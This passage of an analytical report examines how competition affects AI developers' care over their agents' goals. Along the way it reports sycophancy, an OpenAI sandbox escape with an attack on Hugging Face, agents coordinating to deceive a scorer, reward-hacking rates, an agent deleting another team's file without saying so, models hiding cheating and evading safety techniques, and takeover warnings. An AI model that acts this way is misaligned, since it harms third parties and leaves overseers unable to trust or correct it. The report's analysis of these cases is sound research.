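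If so, customers have settled on something between Gwern's fully automatic system and a tool that waits for permission. But the comparison is weakened by the possibility that people who reach 750 sessions trusted the agent more from the start, while warier users gave up. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And because Claude Code asks for approval unless the user changes the settings, some newcomers may not have found that setting.

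In 32% of interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction. When Claude stopped on its own, it was mostly to ask for something, and 35% of those stops offered a choice between approaches. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users therefore specify much of an agent's goal while it works, and an agent left alone for a week would have to do without that guidance.

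In the sample of separate actions, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would still take about eight that it couldn't undo. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on more complex work. Claude classified all the actions, and checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for involvement are probably lower.

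The study covers one company's models, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Sampling by action gives long jobs extra weight, and some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests. The data also predate the much more capable models of late 2026. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, but they may have been watching it for much of that time.

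### What an agent saved GitHub

GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, used AI agents in 2026 to rebuild the program behind its coding agent, Copilot. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, published by the newsletter Engineer's Codex in November 2026, reports that the new program has more than 800,000 lines in the programming language Rust and took about three and a half months to finish. One engineer, supported by a team, directed most of the work. The engineer said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

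The saving depends on the size and pay of that team. Suppose it had five engineers, each costing $250,000 a year.

| Way of doing the work | Engineers' time | AI bill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer with agents, 3.5 months | $73,000 | $120,000 | $193,000 |
| Five engineers with agents, 3.5 months | $365,000 | $120,000 | $485,000 |
| Five engineers alone, one year | $1,250,000 | none | $1,250,000 |
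| Five engineers alone, two years | $2,500,000 | none | $2,500,000 |

Even if all five engineers had worked on the project full time, agents would have cut the cost by 61% to 81%. With one engineer, they would have cut it by 85% to 92%. GitHub also got the new program at least eight months sooner, which could be worth more than the savings to a company with rivals.

This estimate comes from one engineering project, and nobody built the program both ways to check it. The engineer also works for a company that sells coding agents. Rewriting is unusually suitable work for an agent, because the old program shows what the new one should do. If GitHub would never have spent two years of a team's time on the rewrite, it gained a better program for a few hundred thousand dollars rather than saving the cost of that time.

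### Where demand is weak

Few other jobs seem to have produced savings like these. Rijo reports that employers pay less than $75 a month for the average non-coding user of Claude's business subscription. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, no field outside software accounted for more than a few per cent of agents' actions.

Even researchers who write code have often preferred to use AI for advice. In February and March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists for *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Of these, 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. The figures exaggerate the gap because trying something is easier than adopting it, but many respondents evidently had a use for chatbots and had not moved on to agents.

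Later research found that more than half of about 250,000 conversations with Claude involved handing over consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). These users did not necessarily want an agent. Someone who asks for a draft contract has delegated important work, but still decides whether to sign it.

The consultancy McKinsey found 62% of organisations experimenting with agents and only 23% using them at scale, according to Foxxelabs' *Anthropic Files for IPO as AI Agent Race Intensifies Across Enterprise*. The gap includes trials still under way as well as abandoned ones. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations cut back because usage charges were too high. Buyers have also been choosing cheaper models over Anthropic's best one,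 according to a *Financial Times* article that Willison (2026) discusses in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*.

The economist Jason Furman judged in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that signs of productivity gains from AI across the United States were "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%, but that increase comes from spending by developers and their suppliers, and would appear even if the agents were useless.

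Furman's judgement is compatible with a large saving at GitHub. If an activity makes up 2% of the economy and agents halve its cost, total output rises by only about 1%. Growth on the scale of RAND's simulations would require agents to do most kinds of work, but so far customers have bought them mainly for one kind.

### Developers as their own customers

AI companies also use their own agents heavily. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's filing (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

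Code output can grow much faster than the pace of research. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Yet in August the company did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Amdahl's law shows how both could be true. If coding took up about half of research time or less, making it 45 times faster while everything else stayed the same would less than double the speed of research. The Decoder reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. That bottleneck gives the company the reason Gwern described for removing the reviewer.

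Claude has also improved at deciding what to do next. In an internal experiment, it matched a human researcher's judgement at difficult points 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

METR, an outside organization with access to internal data, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research had probably caused most of the speedup. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically faster progress, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported at the start of November that the company was close to it. A week later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models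 rather than what it had observed.

### Which of these makes developers hurry

User demand creates competitive pressure only if users can switch developers. Sacra reports that businesses often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out.

A new release can add a lot to a developer's revenue. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and by Willison's figures its annualised revenue was over $40 billion in August, up 35%, or about $10 billion, since the start of the quarter. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. But Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47%, so OpenAI did not need to take Anthropic's customers to grow. In a market expanding this quickly, a slower developer mostly misses out on new sales.

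Rivals also released similar products close together. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with a coding agent in April and another in May. Two months is a short time to build such a product, so OpenAI had probably started before it saw Anthropic's. The dates fit a race, but they also fit two companies having the same idea once their models became good enough.

Fixed commitments to pay for computing power make losing customers more harmful to a developer. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would lose about $565 million in a month if revenue were 10% lower, and would still owe the same rent. A developer with these commitments has more to lose from a delay than one that pays only for the computing power it uses, even if both have the same customers and rivals.

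Developers' own use of agents could create the strongest pressure, because an advantage in research can grow. A laboratory that works 20% faster than its rival gains two months on it every ten months. If it uses that lead to build better research agents, it pulls ahead even faster. It can also start using a new model internally before releasing it to customers. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the core of the company's business plan is AI that improves AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

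Anthropic seems to take this seriously. It redacted from METR's report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could speed up other developers. However, the evidence that agents speed up research comes largely from one company, and it can't show how much faster Anthropic would have to go with a rival than it would choose to go without one.

Customers also provide less protection when an agent helps to train the next model, because nobody outside the laboratory sees its mistakes. The developer has reason to catch them, since a faulty experiment wastes time and computing power, but it has to do all the checking itself.

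In its accounts, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Removing them all would be one kind of care, but it would put that revenue at risk, and some of them would presumably take their money to a rival.

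## Case reports and comparisons: how carefully developers have set their agents' goals

A developer may leave a fault in an agent's goals because it was in a hurry, didn't know how to do better, or decided that avoiding the fault wasn't worth the time or money. Competition gives developers a reason to hurry and more to lose from delay, but even a developer with no rivals may not know how to do better. Accounts of particular decisions can help distinguish these explanations, though most come from the developers or their critics.

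### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for AI that single-mindedly pursues human approval. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

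OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but the ratings can also favour replies that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

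An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone wanting a flatterer. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering reply 6, while the clicks give the candid reply 5 and the flattering one 9. If w is the weight on the clicks, the scores are

candid: 8(1 − w) + 5w

flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w

The candid reply scores higher when the weight w is below one third. It scores 7.1 against 6.9 at w = 0.3, but 6.8 against 7.2 at w = 0.4, so a small change in the weights can reverse what the model learns. OpenAI had made several changes, including to the model's use of memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

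OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. The release process also had no test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

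The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had just trained the model to get more thumbs-up. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both the training and the test.

OpenAI launched the new version because the numbers were encouraging, despite the unease of a few experienced people, and later called the launch "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

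OpenAI then announced that deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a launch even if the A/B test looked good. It would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also planned to change how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counted for more.

### What OpenAI blamed

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its fuller account, published on 2 May, adds the weakened reward signal, the missing test and the decision to overrule the testers' doubts. Neither account mentions competitors, a deadline or a shortage of time.

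Lack of knowledge explains much of the case, but OpenAI could have avoided some of that ignorance. It had written down that its model should not flatter people, but had not turned this principle into a test that could stop a release. OpenAI also chose to launch even though it knew that some testers were uneasy.

The evidence that OpenAI rushed the update is weaker. Fear of falling behind might explain why it didn't delay the release to investigate what was bothering the testers, but trust in the good test results would explain this too, and that is the reason the company gives. Its silence about competition doesn't show that competition played no part, since a company would have little to gain from admitting that it had cut corners to beat a rival.

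A monopolist might have made the same mistake. Clicks are an easy-to-collect proxy objective for what users want, and any company with a popular chatbot has millions of them. Competition could still have made clicks more attractive as an objective, because a company that fears losing users has more reason to train its model to please them.

### Days instead of months

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it spent on safety testing. According to Investing.com's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and other groups had recently been given only days to assess new models, and that the tests had become less thorough. Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current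 tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

OpenAI replied that it was still prioritising safety, using automated tools and tests on "near final" versions of its models. When the publication Obsolete asked about the story a week later, a spokesperson pointed to the company's new Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI handles its models' most dangerous abilities. OpenAI had published it on 15 April, four days after the *Financial Times* report. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needs automated tests that can keep up, as well as slower "deep dives" by experts.

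Both sides could be right about the facts. If a new model differs only slightly from the last one and software runs most of the tests, a few days might cover work that once took months. But automated tests are best at finding faults someone has already thought of. GPT-4o passed OpenAI's automated tests despite its flattery, though a few people who talked to the model noticed that something was wrong. Testing a nearly finished version can also miss faults, because a late adjustment to the training can change how the model behaves.

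The evidence of haste is stronger here than in the GPT-4o case, because people involved in the testing complained that they had too little time. Investing.com also links the cuts to OpenAI's efforts to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. Still, the comparison with GPT-4 can't isolate the effect of competition, because OpenAI's testing methods and release schedule had also changed.

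Much of the criticism also concerned testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer that neglects those tests is careless, but not necessarily about goals, since a model could pursue exactly what its developer intended and still have those abilities.

Outsiders could do little to check either account. Even a former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised." The company has since given outside testers more access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If the four organisations publish how much time and access they had, future disputes about testing will depend less on anonymous complaints.

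### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also covers the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

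Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and may then adjust its own safeguards only if it:

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment; and
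- remains more protective than the other developer and shares information to support this claim.

The purpose of the final condition, in OpenAI's words, is "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

The clause makes some sense for misuse. A criminal planning a cyberattack will probably choose the capable model with the weakest safeguards. If a rival already offers one with no safeguards, strict limits on OpenAI's model will prevent fewer attacks.

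This reasoning fails when the danger comes from an agent's own goals. If a competitor's booking agent learns to defraud hotels, OpenAI's agent doesn't become any safer, and relaxing the checks on it would add a second source of fraud. The framework describes safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models separately, but the clause doesn't distinguish between them. The condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from relaxing its checks on misaligned models, though OpenAI itself judges whether a change meets that condition.

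The requirement to remain more protective than a rival also sets only a limit that moves with the rival's own safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 9 and a careless competitor at 3. This requirement alone would let OpenAI fall to just above 3. If the competitor then fell to 1, OpenAI could fall to just above 1.

The clause describes a deliberate trade-off that OpenAI might make in future. It shows that the company foresaw competitive pressure, but not that it gave in. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment, so outsiders should at least be able to find out if it uses the clause.

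In another change to the framework, which took effect immediately, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion through the Model Spec and its rules for users instead. OpenAI deliberately narrowed the framework, but its stated reason had nothing to do with rivals.

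OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework (version 2) on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classified the company's Astra model as the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework.

### Why Anthropic changed its promises

Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) still says on its policy page that it wanted the approach to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". "Exportable" suggests that other companies could adopt it, which would reduce the disadvantage of being careful.

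Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticises it for abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He says Anthropic argued that blindly following that commitment would not make the world safer, given the competition.

Anthropic (2026) described the revision more positively in its announcement, as a way to "reinforce what has worked well to date" and improve the rest, and promised more transparency and accountability. The new policy includes recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which, like version 3.0, has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to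 Competitors".

Holden Karnofsky, who argued for tool AI in 2012, was one advocate of the changes. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person defence of the revision, argues that people should judge each change on its merits, because otherwise companies may become afraid to admit mistakes. The post says that "it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," but that not every change should be hard.

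GovAI has some sympathy with this view. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it wouldn't follow in practice. It also values the risk reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It worries most that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding adequate countermeasures. If they do, Anthropic's response to competition will have increased the pressure on other companies.

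Whether stopping alone would make the world safer depends on how rivals react, and Gan's model predicts a less helpful reaction than the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A company can convince rivals that it will stay cautious by promising to, but only if they expect it to keep the promise. Anthropic has probably made its future promises less persuasive by revising its earlier one.

This is the clearest case of a deliberate trade-off in which competition was among the reasons given. But Anthropic changed what it had promised, and a company can take the same precautions after weakening a promise, or test its models badly without breaking one. The abandoned commitment also concerned whether to go ahead with a dangerous model, and included little about how to specify the model's goals.

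### An escape and two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents engaged in reward hacking, a failure that did involve their goals. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on computers that should have kept them offline. They broke out and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

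OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. But OpenAI had also made choices about where to look. It says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly the internal use and reinforcement learning of its most advanced models.

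OpenAI's new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. This adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the model. That cost gives any developer a reason to monitor selectively, though OpenAI doesn't say that it had skipped monitoring to save money or time.

OpenAI's next steps are evidence against a simple race to the bottom. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It said the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also began applying its main alignment methods at more stages of training, partly to discourage models from exploiting weaknesses in their scoring.

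Anthropic slowed down too, specifically to avoid giving its models bad goals. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a critical commentary, it paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning to do from the training data.

Both companies were competing closely when they accepted these delays. However, OpenAI paused for two weeks after a public failure, which is easier to justify to investors than pausing to prevent one. OpenAI's greater caution has lasted at least some months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involved tools.

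### The same race, different rates of cheating

If competition alone determined how carefully developers set their agents' goals, competing companies would produce agents with similar faults. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison that includes a test of reward hacking, or how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The table gives some of the results for 20 models, including further figures from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

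| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

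Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran every variant of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

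The small differences may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of Gemini 4 Neon. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%.

Cheating rates can vary widely between models from the same company. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, although the company faced largely the same rivals with both. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. Competitive pressure on a company as a whole therefore can't be the only influence on how often its models cheat.

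Competition could still be one of the influences. Developers in the same race don't all feel the same pressure, and a company that is behind may take more risks than the leader. A company may also put less effort into a cheap model if its buyers care mainly about price. A cheating rate measures the result of a developer's work rather than the care that went into it. Two equally careful companies could get different results because one had found a better training method.

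Another comparison ranked the developers differently. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated at least some of the time. The institute counted any action that was prohibited or outside the scope of the task as cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rate as 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's newer models did better than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's test, perhaps because OpenAI changed its training after the Hugging Face attack. But the two tests also used different tasks, so comparing them can't show how much OpenAI improved.

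The models in the UK test often failed to admit their cheating when questioned, and called it wrong less than half the time. Earlier models were more willing to condemn it. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models from several developers exploited faults in the scoring code, even though they showed that they knew users didn't want this and rejected such strategies when asked. These models hadn't misunderstood the request, so explaining the user's wishes more fully might not have stopped them.

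OpenAI could see some of this during training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the research group MIRI, reproduces the written reasoning of OpenAI models as they decided to cheat. One passage considers reading a variable inside the test and concludes, "This hack can satisfy the test." A developer that reads such passages knows about the fault, so releasing the model without fixing it would be a decision about cost or time.

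Public comparisons like this one could lead developers to compete on honesty as well as speed and price, because customers could use them to choose agents. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private tests to developers. It keeps the test questions secret so they don't end up in training data. Developers could still train their models on similar questions, and experiments at Anthropic suggest that this might improve a model's score more than its behaviour.

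### How well careful training works

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training older Claude models to behave well. They measured misbehaviour with a set of fictional dilemmas and separately audited the models' behaviour.

The obvious method was to train a model on cases that resembled the test. This improved its score on the test but not in the audits. The model had apparently learned how to handle one kind of dilemma without becoming better behaved in general.

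Training on different material worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from acting in a dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AI behaves well also helped.

These results suggest that setting a model's goals carefully includes auditing it on cases unlike those it was trained on. Without such an audit, a hurried developer could train on cases like those in the test, see a better score and release the model without discovering that the improvement was narrow. OpenAI lacked this kind of check for sycophancy when it judged GPT-4o by the same kind of clicks it had used as a reward.

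However, the advice training need not take longer than the obvious method. Once researchers have found a method that works, a company in a race can use it as easily as a monopolist can. Publishing such methods could therefore improve agents' goals without slowing developers down.

But the success may not extend very far. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carried over to new situations and the obvious one did not, but it suggests that their best results are not yet typical.

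A booking agent trained to be honest about hotel prices might still mislead a customer about a refund, even if its developer took every precaution it knew of and had all the time it wanted. Nobody yet knows how to make good behaviour carry over reliably from one situation to another. Competition didn't cause this problem, but it may affect whether a developer that knows about it releases the agent anyway.

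## Surveys, statements and agreements: what experts and developers say about the pressure

Companies seldom explain why they released an agent with a known fault, so researchers have also asked experts how dangerous they expect the race to be. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries.

### What the experts expect

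The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters.

Experts rated each risk by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

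Saeri and colleagues defined one of the risks, "competitive dynamics", as developers or states racing to build and use AI for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Its mean severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest.

| Risk | Mean severity | Catastrophe, no new measures | Catastrophe, pragmatic measures | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
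| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 16.6% average runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. It describes how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts, so the true probability could easily lie outside it. The average also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. It would have been almost the same if half of them had answered 3% and half 30%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe.

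The definition already assumes that racing makes developers release unsafe systems. An expert who thought competition made AI safer could express this only by giving most of the points to the lowest levels of harm. Readers therefore can't use the answers to separate the claim that rivals speed each other up from the claim that speed reduces care. The answers also don't isolate concern about badly specified goals, because an unsafe system might instead have weak protection against criminals.

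The panel was probably more worried than most people who work on AI. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers may be unusually concerned, and that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do.

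Many panellists also co-authored the study, and its co-authors include The Anh Han and Oliver Sourbut, who have modelled AI races and delegation. People who build such models are well placed to judge the danger, but their answers are not independent evidence that the models are right.

Every expert was also asked to choose the three risks that concerned them most, and competition was not among the five most popular choices. One explanation is that the severity ratings came only from people who said they knew about AI races, and they may take races more seriously than their colleagues.

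The last column of the table is more encouraging. Saeri and colleagues warn that the most severe risks had the most room to fall, but competition fell furthest in relative terms too, even though it started lower than the other three. The experts seem to have thought that ordinary measures could do a lot about racing. However, the scenario was deliberately brief, so each expert had to imagine the measures. It also assumed that companies and governments would adopt them, which competition makes difficult.

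### What Anthropic told investors

An expert loses little if an estimate is wrong, but a company selling shares can be sued over false statements or important omissions in its registration document. Anthropic filed its document in October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic warns that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports. The warning suggests that the company expects precautions to harm its business more because it has rivals. But lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of, since an omission is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than an unnecessary warning. The statement is therefore weak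 evidence of how large the harm would be, and no evidence that Anthropic has skipped a precaution to avoid it.

The document also reports that Anthropic did delay pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, as a precaution. The delay lasted more than a month while the company strengthened its defences against theft of the finished model. A month could be expensive, because Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 45% in a quarter, or about 13% a month. If the delay held back all of this growth by a month, revenue would be about 12% lower than otherwise until the company caught up. The real loss was probably smaller, because existing models stayed on sale.

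Competition may have encouraged developers to protect their models from theft, since a thief could pass a model to a rival. Developers have a weaker commercial reason to wait a month while they look for a rare fault in a model's goals.

Anthropic's warnings about goals mostly concern its own use of its models in research, including safety research. A model with bad goals could undermine that research or introduce faults into the training of later models. Anthropic also says its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". If so, extra time for testing will help less than it used to, because a careful developer could run every test it has and still miss a model's bad goals.

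Nolan also quotes a leading developer's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that liability can't deter accidents too large for a company to pay for.

The law gives Anthropic's directors some room to give up revenue for safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty does not specify how much revenue the directors should give up.

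Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, because it wants to sound as normal as possible. He also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, which is what Gan's model would predict.

Investors were not deterred by the warnings. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they opened 34% higher on 19 November, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI has postponed its own share sale. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company without public shareholders faces less pressure for quick results, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30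 billion at the time from private investors, who also want a return.

### A warning about training

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

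Christiano knows these training methods unusually well, and tests by Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute found models cheating on tasks, which supports the second half of his concern. But cheating on a task is much weaker evidence that a model would take over. A model that deletes another team's file to free up space has a badly specified goal, but it may have no plan that lasts beyond the task. Christiano also gave no number for "high risk", so it is hard to compare with the Delphi panel's percentages.

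His explanation does not depend on competition, although a developer without rivals would have more time to look for a better way to reward its models.

### The case that competition improves safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes competition can also make developers more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and rivals copy it because they would otherwise lose staff, customers or public approval.

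His main example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

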